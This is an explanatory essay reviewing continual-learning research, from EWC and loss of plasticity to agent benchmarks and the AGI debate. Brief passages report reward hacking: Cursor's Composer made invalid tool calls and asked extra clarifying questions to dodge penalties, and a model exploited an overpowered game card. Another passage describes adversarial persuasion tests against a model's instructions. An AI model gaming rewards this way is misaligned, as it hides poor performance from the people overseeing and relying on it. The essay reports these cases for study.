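To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added random noise to its weights. The noise affected the score even when, by their estimate of the weights' importance, it should have made no difference. Their method therefore seems to have underestimated how much some weights mattered. Long sequences of tasks cause a further problem, because each task adds constraints and leaves fewer weights free to change. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that EWC had difficulty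 maintaining performance on old tasks as their number grew. The word "overcoming" in the title of the 2016 paper was therefore too strong, although EWC greatly reduced forgetting.

### Networks that become slow to learn

Besides forgetting, a network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A person with this problem might remember school well but find each new subject harder than the last.

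Dohare and colleagues, including the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, showed that a network can lose some of its ability to learn new tasks. Using pictures of a thousand kinds of object, they trained a network to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses, tested it on new pictures of those two, and then moved on to another pair. Each task had 1,200 training pictures, and the tasks did not get harder over time. Forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the network's score, because each test covered only the current pair. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the same as the accuracy of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions.

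Dohare and colleagues examined networks that had trained for a long time and found that many units had become dormant, producing almost no output whatever the input. Others had become too similar to each other to be useful. Weights had also grown large, which makes them harder to change. Several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

This can happen even when the task doesn't change. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about three million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the data changes whenever the learner's behaviour does, even if the environment stays the same.

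Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is a small change to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Training normally starts from small random weights, and the variety among them gives the network many different features to build on. Continual backpropagation restores some of this variety by resetting a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It rates the usefulness u of each unit with a running average:

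u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and the sum is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit gets a low rating if it is usually inactive or its output hardly affects the next layer. When the algorithm resets a unit, it gives the incoming connections new random weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new random weights don't initially affect the network's output. The algorithm then protects the new unit from resets for a while, because its rating starts at zero and it would otherwise be the next one reset. Resets are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one reset for every 200 updates.

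That experiment started with five classes of image and added five more at a time, up to 100. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, while continual backpropagation eliminated this loss of accuracy. Simply penalising large weights also helped in many of the experiments.

Continual backpropagation doesn't solve forgetting, though. In the hundred-class experiment, the network kept training on the old classes along with the new ones, so the experiment didn't test whether it would forget them. The rating could even make forgetting worse, because it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. A unit essential to a task the network hasn't seen for a while might get a low rating and be reset next. EWC protects such units, but by making them harder to change. Any complete method will have to balance preserving old knowledge with staying able to learn.

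It is also unclear how much plasticity a leading language model would lose. Dohare and colleagues found that larger networks lost less plasticity but still lost some, and they considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

### Weight updates in language models

More recent work tries to let language models keep learning without retraining all of their weights. In Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, Google researchers start from the observation that an ordinary language model has parts that work at two extreme speeds. One part responds to every new token, while the weights that hold its long-term knowledge never change after training. They add blocks that change at speeds in between. Each block has an interval C, and its weights θ stay the same until C steps have passed. Then they change all at once:

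θ ← θ − (sum over the last C steps of learning rate × gradient)

The gradient is the direction that increases the errors, so the weights move the opposite way. A block that updates every 500 tokens changes twenty times for each change in a block that updates every 10,000. When new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it, and the design lets the fast block recover it.

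To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama models, with about three and eight billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models beat both EWC and ordinary in-context learning at sorting text into a growing set of categories. In another test, models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning did much worse than it had with only one language, while a version with three extra levels of memory almost avoided the drop.

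Liu told Transformer that this was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". That seems fair, since even the slow blocks change eventually. Behrouz also doubted that the method would be enough. The paper usefully points out that many other methods that update weights while a model is in use are a form of in-context learning, because the changes last only as long as the current context. An assistant using one of these methods would start its next conversation without what it had learned in the last one.

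A more common approach leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds a correction to them that is the product of two smaller tables of numbers, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together these have 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, so the old skills are not permanently lost. But the add-on can still interfere with those skills while it is in use, and training it on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. Its capacity is also limited. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for producing a motorcycle repair manual.

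In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) combined such an add-on with replay while a model was in use. Their system saves the model's recent conversations, each with a score from a program that checks whether the model followed its rules. A second process trains the add-on on random samples of these conversations and regularly loads the new version into the running model. Replay here is mainly meant to help the model learn more from each conversation, since a real customer won't repeat the same one dozens of times. Training became unstable when the system reused old conversations for too long, because the model had changed since producing them.

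They tested the system on 100 scenarios in which another model tried to persuade an eight-billion-weight model to break its instructions, changing tactics as its target improved. The original model resisted 27.2% of the time. It resisted 24.1% of the time when examples from earlier scenarios were added to its context, and 75.2% after the best of three training methods. The trained model also lost less of what it had gained on earlier scenarios, 4.2 percentage points compared with 8.9 for the model given examples. Changing the weights worked much better than adding examples in this test. But the scenarios were all of the same kind, so the results don't show whether training made the model worse at anything else.

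*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on a wider range of problems, again with an eight-billion-weight model. In one experiment, the model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then to answer questions about biology.

- A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, improved the financial score by almost 40% and lost nearly all of this after the biology stage.
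- SDFT, which trains the weights but keeps the model's answers close to those of its previous version, was the only method to finish all three tasks at or above its starting scores.

The first result shows that a model can lose skills without any change to its weights, because new instructions can displace old ones. Arize would not call this catastrophic forgetting, because it limits that term to changes in shared weights. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who kept a copy of the old instructions can restore them.

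SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers took facts from four monthly versions of Wikipedia and trained the model on the ones that had changed. Between the first update and the third, SDFT's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, handled the changed facts better, but it got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was mostly noise. No method did well at everything, and the best choice depended on what was changing.

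Some theory supports using reinforcement learning to limit forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates a teacher's answers, including their style, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer in any style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simplified classification problem, that copying the teacher's style can cause errors on an old task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none. The advantage is temporary, because the errors from supervised fine-tuning eventually disappear with more training.

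### What companies do with user feedback

These language-model experiments used models with a few billion weights, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is probably the closest thing to continual learning in a widely used product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse at anything. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor had already used the approach for its autocomplete model, Tab, and notes that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

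In a comparison run on real users, updates to Composer 1.5 increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains are useful but small, and they concern only one type of work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a more conventional training method for the later Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an index of coding agents. Cursor took the openly available weights of the Kimi 2.5 model, trained them further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment.

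A model that learns from live feedback can also learn the wrong behavior. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer then began to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, since this avoided a penalty. At another point it asked more and more clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

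Composer learns from its users as a group, so the office worker's remark about April would be lost among billions of tokens. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Those versions would come closer to learning what she wants.

No leading AI company appears to update a model's weights from one person's conversations and keep the updated model for that person. In early 2026, the publication Transformer reported that praising a leading model in a chat did not change its weights. No one seems to have published a demonstration that a model as large as the leading ones can keep learning new skills for months without losing old ones.

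A LoRA add-on takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so storage is not the main obstacle to personal updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* emphasises trust more than storage. A company would need to protect private data, stop people from deliberately teaching the model bad behaviour, check each update for forgetting and be able to undo it.

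## Tests of whether AI agents learn from experience

Someone has to check that an assistant has learned something, regardless of whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in a file. A high score doesn't show this, because the system may have been able to do the task from the start, and a score may rise only because the later problems are easier. The usual tests don't measure learning at all. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object that developers test a system before release and assume the results will hold for every user from then on. An assistant that learns from use will soon differ from one user to the next.

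### The gain from experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning by giving a system the same series of problems under two conditions. In one, the system keeps whatever it has stored from earlier problems. In the other, the testers wipe its memory before every problem. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare tasks with different scoring, they divide it by the most the system could have gained:

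normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Each reward is an average over the whole series. The table works this out for three imaginary assistants with made-up scores out of 100.

| Assistant | With experience | Without | Gain | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 29% |
| C | 85 | 80 | 5 | 25% |

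Agent A performs better than agent B but has learned nothing. Agent C gained only five points, but it could have gained at most twenty, so it ranks close to B for learning.

A system that starts out poorly can look like a good learner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalised gain of 18.2%, but even with experience it did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 did without any. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward as well as gain.

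### Six kinds of work

The problems in each series share a hidden pattern that a model can't know from its training. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering these quirks.

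In another task, the agent works out from 90 scans which radio channels are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, so an agent without memory will miss some. Improvement on this task shows that the agent remembered what it had seen, but does not show that it learned a skill. The other four tasks are fixing problems in a shared codebase, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patient survival from inconsistent studies, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

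The largest normalised gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. It learned most clearly in the sales and radio tasks and hardly at all in the codebase, patient and poker tasks. The next table compares five ways of keeping experience, all with GPT-5.4. A reward of 0% equals the performance of GPT-5.4 without experience, and 100% is the maximum.

| Where the experience goes | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
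| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, which compacts long histories | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms purpose-built memory systems. It did earn more reward, but Mem0, one of the memory systems, gained as much from experience. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ slightly, Mem0 leads on gain by 22.4% to 18.9%. The margins of error are large, at about nine points for the plain version and six for Mem0. An agent can also keep its full history only while it fits in the context window, and these series have just 12 to 120 problems each.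 None of the systems updates its weights, so the results don't cover methods that do.

### Improving during one long job

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures improvement within a single task. Its 134 tasks include scientific data analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which sends back scores or comments. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far, S, follows a simple curve over time t:

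S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve fits the data extremely closely. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

A rising best-so-far score isn't by itself evidence of learning, because it can never fall and even random attempts would push it up. *EdgeBench* therefore compares one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour attempts on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. Experience helped, although some of the 6.9-point difference may come from keeping half-finished work, which was lost between the separate attempts.

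In one run, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the raw data. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mainly because the judge's feedback showed which part of the analysis was worst and the agent concentrated on that part.

The widely quoted result is that learning speed doubles about every three months. "Learning speed" here means the points a model gains in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models' first attempts scored about the same, around seven points. It rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models also improved their scores with a larger share of their submissions, so they weren't just trying more often. The trend probably combines faster learning with greater ability, because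 a better programmer could start from the same score and gain more in two hours without learning anything about the particular task. The result also doesn't show whether models carry over what they learn to the next task. ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning within one game, has the same limitation.

### Carrying lessons to the next task

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how an agent does on the same puzzles with and without earlier experience. The agent hears a strange story and has 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation. It tries each story with no preparation, and again after six other stories whose solutions it has seen. Since the answers are all different, the agent should carry over a way of asking questions.

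Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points. All five models scored 39 to 57 points higher on average when they also saw part of a model dialogue about the story, but most of that improvement disappeared when these hints were removed.

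A second test has a person teach the agent a computation with one example and then give it a new input. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the answer to the example with an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 78% and 34%. Models can evidently reuse a method that someone hands them, but find it much harder to work one out from a result. (Attempts that ran out of time counted as wrong, which made the second condition harder still.)

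In the third test, the agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. The test doesn't compare the agent with one that lacks experience, so it measures steady management more than learning. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version of the year $495 ahead, but it recovered so late that its balance averaged $10 below zero over the year.

Learning from experience is harder in research, since the lessons of one project may not apply to the next. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with half an hour for each problem. The problems came from nine families, including traffic forecasting and finding the equation behind noisy data. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

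All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. The measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the half hour, and it counts as zero until the agent has a working solution. In a hypothetical example, an agent that reaches 80 points after five minutes and stays there averages 67, while one that reaches 80 after 15 minutes averages 40, even though both finish with the same score.

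| Agent | Gain in search | Gain in final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The real results were similar. The experienced agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. They led because their first working solution came earlier or was better, and after that they improved no faster than the agents that had started afresh. An early lead is still useful if computing time is expensive, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions.

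Qin and colleagues also tested what the agents carried over from earlier experiments. On one series of forecasting problems, every agent started afresh but could read summary cards from those experiments. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from an unrelated series improved the final results about as much as relevant ones did, so at least some of the benefit had little to do with the specific lessons. Very specific cards could do harm, and in one case they kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model. Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

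### An exam without a control group

The largest test of linked professional work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 industry experts wrote. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations, and each task has five levels. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the design is missing, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the design, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later levels draw on earlier ones. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average, and failing a level ends the task.

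The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. It could revise each failed submission once after feedback. With one submission per level and no feedback, it cleared 42.2%. Scores depended heavily on the harness, with the same six models averaging 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

These numbers don't measure how much an agent improved. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would finish all five levels in about 24% of tasks (0.75⁵) and clear about 46% of levels overall, almost exactly matching Opus 5's results. Opus may still have learned, because later levels have longer checklists and an agent that learned nothing might have done worse on them. To find out, the testers would have to run the exam again with the agent's stored knowledge reset before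 each task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't report results for it. Allowing revisions raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but this increase combines the effects of feedback and a second try.

### When the same request comes back

The office worker who explains her financial year to the assistant on Monday only needs it to get the same request right on Tuesday. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this kind of learning with 97 simulated requests to a bank. The agent could search the bank's rules, which were spread over about 700 policy documents. Each request came up four times, from a simulated customer whose wording sometimes changed. After each conversation, the agent could write rules to an external memory, such as what to do when a customer describes a certain situation, but its weights stayed frozen.

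Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it was also given the correct series of actions after a failure. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first round, before the agent had any feedback on the request. Sonnet completed 26 of the 97 requests in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

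An obvious objection is that the memory just stores answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent has to recognise when a rule applies, and that the rules also helped a different model. Mistral succeeded 28.9% of the time when it could read the rules Sonnet had written. That makes simple copying less likely, but the test still used the same 97 requests. When an agent met a request for the first time, it did about as well as one with no memory, even late in the round, when the memory already held lessons from most of the other requests. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depends on its own rule. Either way, the experiment is good evidence of learning from corrections and offers almost none of transfer to new problems. (All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.)

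Agents also sometimes failed at requests they had solved in the previous round. Learning from corrections let Mistral solve twice as many requests as learning from verdicts alone, but it repeated a success in the next round only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for verdicts alone.

### When the environment changes

Remembering everything can hurt an agent's performance when the facts change. Halfway through a database task by Asawa and colleagues, the tables are renamed and some columns change format. Many agents held on to early, mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

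Asawa and colleagues split the gain in two to measure retention and adaptation separately. The gain on the first problem after conditions change shows how much old knowledge is still useful, since the agent hasn't yet had any feedback on the new conditions. The gain on later problems shows how well it adapts. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context had almost no gain on the first problem, so nearly all its learning came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well, presumably because a notepad preserves general conclusions and a full history preserves recent details.

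Not every "change" in the benchmark is real. In the radio task, the set of channels stays the same throughout and later scans only reveal more of it, so an agent never has to unlearn anything.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Two reports from the first week of July 2026 tested different kinds of learning and reached results that look contradictory. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found little sign that leading models learned from experience. Epoch AI had the models play a complex game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly and looked for better play in the later games. Six days later, *EdgeBench* reported that leading models' learning speed was doubling every three months. It let agents keep improving one piece of work, with feedback from a judge, and counted only their best version. An agent can be good at this and still start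 its next piece of work no better prepared.

The studies also differ in what they count as success and in which models they tested.

| Study | What counts as success | Newest models tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *EdgeBench* | a better result later in the same job | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Asawa and colleagues | doing better on related problems than with memory wiped | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
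| Cheng and colleagues | doing better on a new puzzle or input after earlier ones | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | faster or better research than a fresh agent | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | completing linked assignments | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tablan and colleagues | handling the same request next time | Claude Sonnet 5 |

None of the six studies includes GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. In late November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the twelve systems from the original paper. A claim based on these studies that "today's" models can't learn from experience is about models from the first half of 2026 or the summer.

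The board-game result has already changed. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI now compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two. In July the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with the longer practice, and other leading models were achieving two or three more. The models keep what they learn in notes and in summaries of earlier play. An outside audit in July had found that they left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes.

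Astra's very high scores on the game are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and discovering the trick is arguably a kind of learning. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning the game was meant to test.

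## Whether continual learning is the last hurdle or one of several

Agents now learn something from notes and earlier attempts, but in most tests the gains were small, and lessons often failed to carry over to new problems. How much this matters depends on which of three claims one accepts. Continual learning might be necessary for AGI, it might be enough to turn today's models into AGI, or AI might need it to have a large effect on the economy, whatever anyone calls the result. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. For example, the calculator changed office work without learning anything, and a system could keep learning for years and still be too unreliable to employ.

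### The case that it is the main missing piece

The best-known argument comes from a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive, but they had no way to get better over time. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

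The models did improve within a session. Their first suggestions for an essay were bad, but after Patel showed them his own version of a paragraph, they wrote a decent next one. They retained none of this in the next session. Compaction, which replaces a long session with a summary, didn't solve the problem either. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement to a program that Patel and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

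Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will manage it, however good the notes become.

Patel's main conclusion was that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on these jobs was easy to collect. But Patel also came close to saying that continual learning would be enough for much more than AGI. Copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job in the world. He thought this system might quickly become a superintelligence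 without any better algorithms.

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the lack of lasting memory as a central weakness, and warn of "amnesia" in a system that scores well on everything else. Their argument concerns only whether continual learning is necessary for AGI. Under their definition, a system that scores zero for memory storage isn't AGI, because a well-educated adult can store new memories. They say their score doesn't directly predict automation, so the zero doesn't support Patel's estimate of how many jobs AI could take over.

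Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a good objection in a reply to Patel's essay. At the time, models couldn't match a human programmer who had three hours for a task. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so something other than a lack of continual learning must have been holding the models back. Greenblatt thought they were bad at acting on their own or got confused. But this objection has weakened as models have become better at programming. By November 2026, GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be Patel's video editor, as he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A lack of raw ability explains that less convincingly than it explained the failures of 2025.

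### Henry Molaison

If continual learning is necessary for general intelligence, no one should have general intelligence without it. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., is a possible counterexample. In 1953, at 27, he had experimental brain surgery for epilepsy. Afterwards, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Remembering H.M* recounts, he could not form new memories. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. Yet he scored about normal or above on intelligence tests.

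Most people would call Molaison generally intelligent, so his case is evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning. It doesn't fully refute the claim, because he had already been learning for 27 years and had picked up the vocabulary and arithmetic he needed for the tests. His case shows that intelligence can survive losing the ability to form new conscious memories, but not that it could have developed without that ability. Someone who thinks a frozen model could be AGI can accept this and say that training takes the place of the 27 years.

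Molaison could still learn some things. With practice he became better at tracing a star seen only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia*, found that he had learned something about people who became famous after his operation. His brain was therefore still changing with experience, unlike the weights of a frozen model. But a model's context window holds far more than Molaison could keep in mind at once.

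The main definitions of AGI would treat a machine with Molaison's abilities differently.

| Definition | Would it qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality | yes |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | perhaps, if most of the tasks are short and learning new skills isn't a strict requirement |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten abilities | no, because it would lose most of the ten points for storage |
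| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most valuable work | no, but neither would any one person |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | there is no pass mark, but it would lose reward wherever an early lesson matters much later |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | no, although it might do well at one short game |

So Molaison's case is evidence that continual learning is unnecessary mainly under definitions of general intelligence that a system could meet in a single sitting. He had a normal IQ, but he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life and could not have done a job that required him to remember the previous day's instructions. This fits Patel's view that raw intelligence isn't the main thing that makes people useful to an employer.

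### Other hurdles, and how they stand in late 2026

Even if AGI requires continual learning, it may require other things that models also lack. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It argues that language models have made no progress on any of them. Others would add open-ended invention and visual reasoning. GPT-5 scored only four points out of ten for vision as a whole.

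Richard Sutton, who worked with Dohare on networks that lose the ability to learn, has a more basic objection. He considers language models at most part of intelligence, because they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns from what happens when it acts. On this view, a better memory wouldn't be enough, since the model would still lack goals of its own and a way to find out whether it had achieved them. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this objection, but it normally stops when the developer releases the model.

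Models have made the most progress on planning. In the spring, leading models failed to form plans in simple games, but by September Astra was finishing nearly every level. Agents also work on one job for twelve hours and keep improving it. There is much less evidence about plans that last for months. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis lasted that long, but the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided it.

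Vision has improved too, judging by Astra's score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. But models still don't seem to learn from moving images as people do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He evidently doesn't think AI can do either yet.

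The evidence on data efficiency is mixed. Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3, but models still need far more practice than a person does during training. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that sells simulated workplaces to AI companies, which buy them by the thousand. To teach a model about buying companies across borders with borrowed money, for example, an expert prepares documents and spreadsheets and sets the criteria for success. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, likens this to the expert systems of the 1980s, except that the experts now supply worked examples instead of rules. He takes the need for so much expert help as a sign that models lack the core of learning that AGI must have.

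Reliability is still a clear weakness. The best agent in *Continual Learning Exam* finished all five levels in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and agents in the bank experiment sometimes failed at requests they had handled in the previous round. Both tests predate Astra, so newer models may do better.

Generalisation is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Astra's success on private games is evidence against this, at least for games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thinks the key question is how robustly Astra can model a new environment, and nobody outside OpenAI could answer that when Astra came out.

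The evidence is thinnest for open-ended invention. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little sign that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Demis Hassabis thinks the next hurdle for AI is learning to ask questions and not only to answer them, according to *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which he expects in two to three years. But hardly any educated adults have founded a field of mathematics, so invention of this kind is a hurdle only if the definition of AGI requires a system to match the best human minds.

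Language models have now made progress on at least one of these items, but only planning could perhaps be crossed off, and only for tasks with clear goals.

A defender of the "missing piece" view could reply that most of the list is one problem. Patel argued in December 2025 that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, since people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. A machine that learned as people do would need no special programme for picking up dishes. It might also become reliable through practice, as people do.

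This is plausible for a learner as good as a human, but continual learning by itself is a narrower ability. A network could retain every lesson and still need a thousand examples to learn each one, or fail to apply any of them to a slightly different case. Learning like a human also requires data efficiency and generalisation, so solving continual learning in the strict sense would leave those two problems unsolved.

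Patel himself had stopped treating continual learning as sufficient by then. He noted that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning had each seemed to be the last bottleneck, but AGI hadn't arrived. By AGI he meant something like completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected to say in 2030 that models had made great progress on continual learning but that they "also need X, Y, and Z".

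### Whether notes and retraining will do instead

Others think AI companies don't need to solve continual learning. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", an irresistible puzzle that distracts researchers from what matters. He thinks scaling existing systems will produce something people can't distinguish from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, attributes Patel's trouble with essays to a lack of skill with the tools. He argues that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of good examples and load them at the start of each session.

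Mowshowitz's suggestion seems right for style, and would also work for the office worker's financial year. Patel's comparison with saxophone students is a stronger objection to notes in general. He repeats it in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) and says that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. AI Engineer similarly distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, where learning would mean refining what the model knows and applying it elsewhere.

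The saxophone analogy may understate how much notes can help, because the students in the story are beginners, while a leading model is more like a professional who has joined a new band. A page of notes on how the bandleader likes the solos might be all the professional needs. Playing an instrument is also unusually hard to put into words, while much office work already consists of words. So notes should work best when the model has the general skill and lacks only local knowledge, and worst when the skill itself is new.

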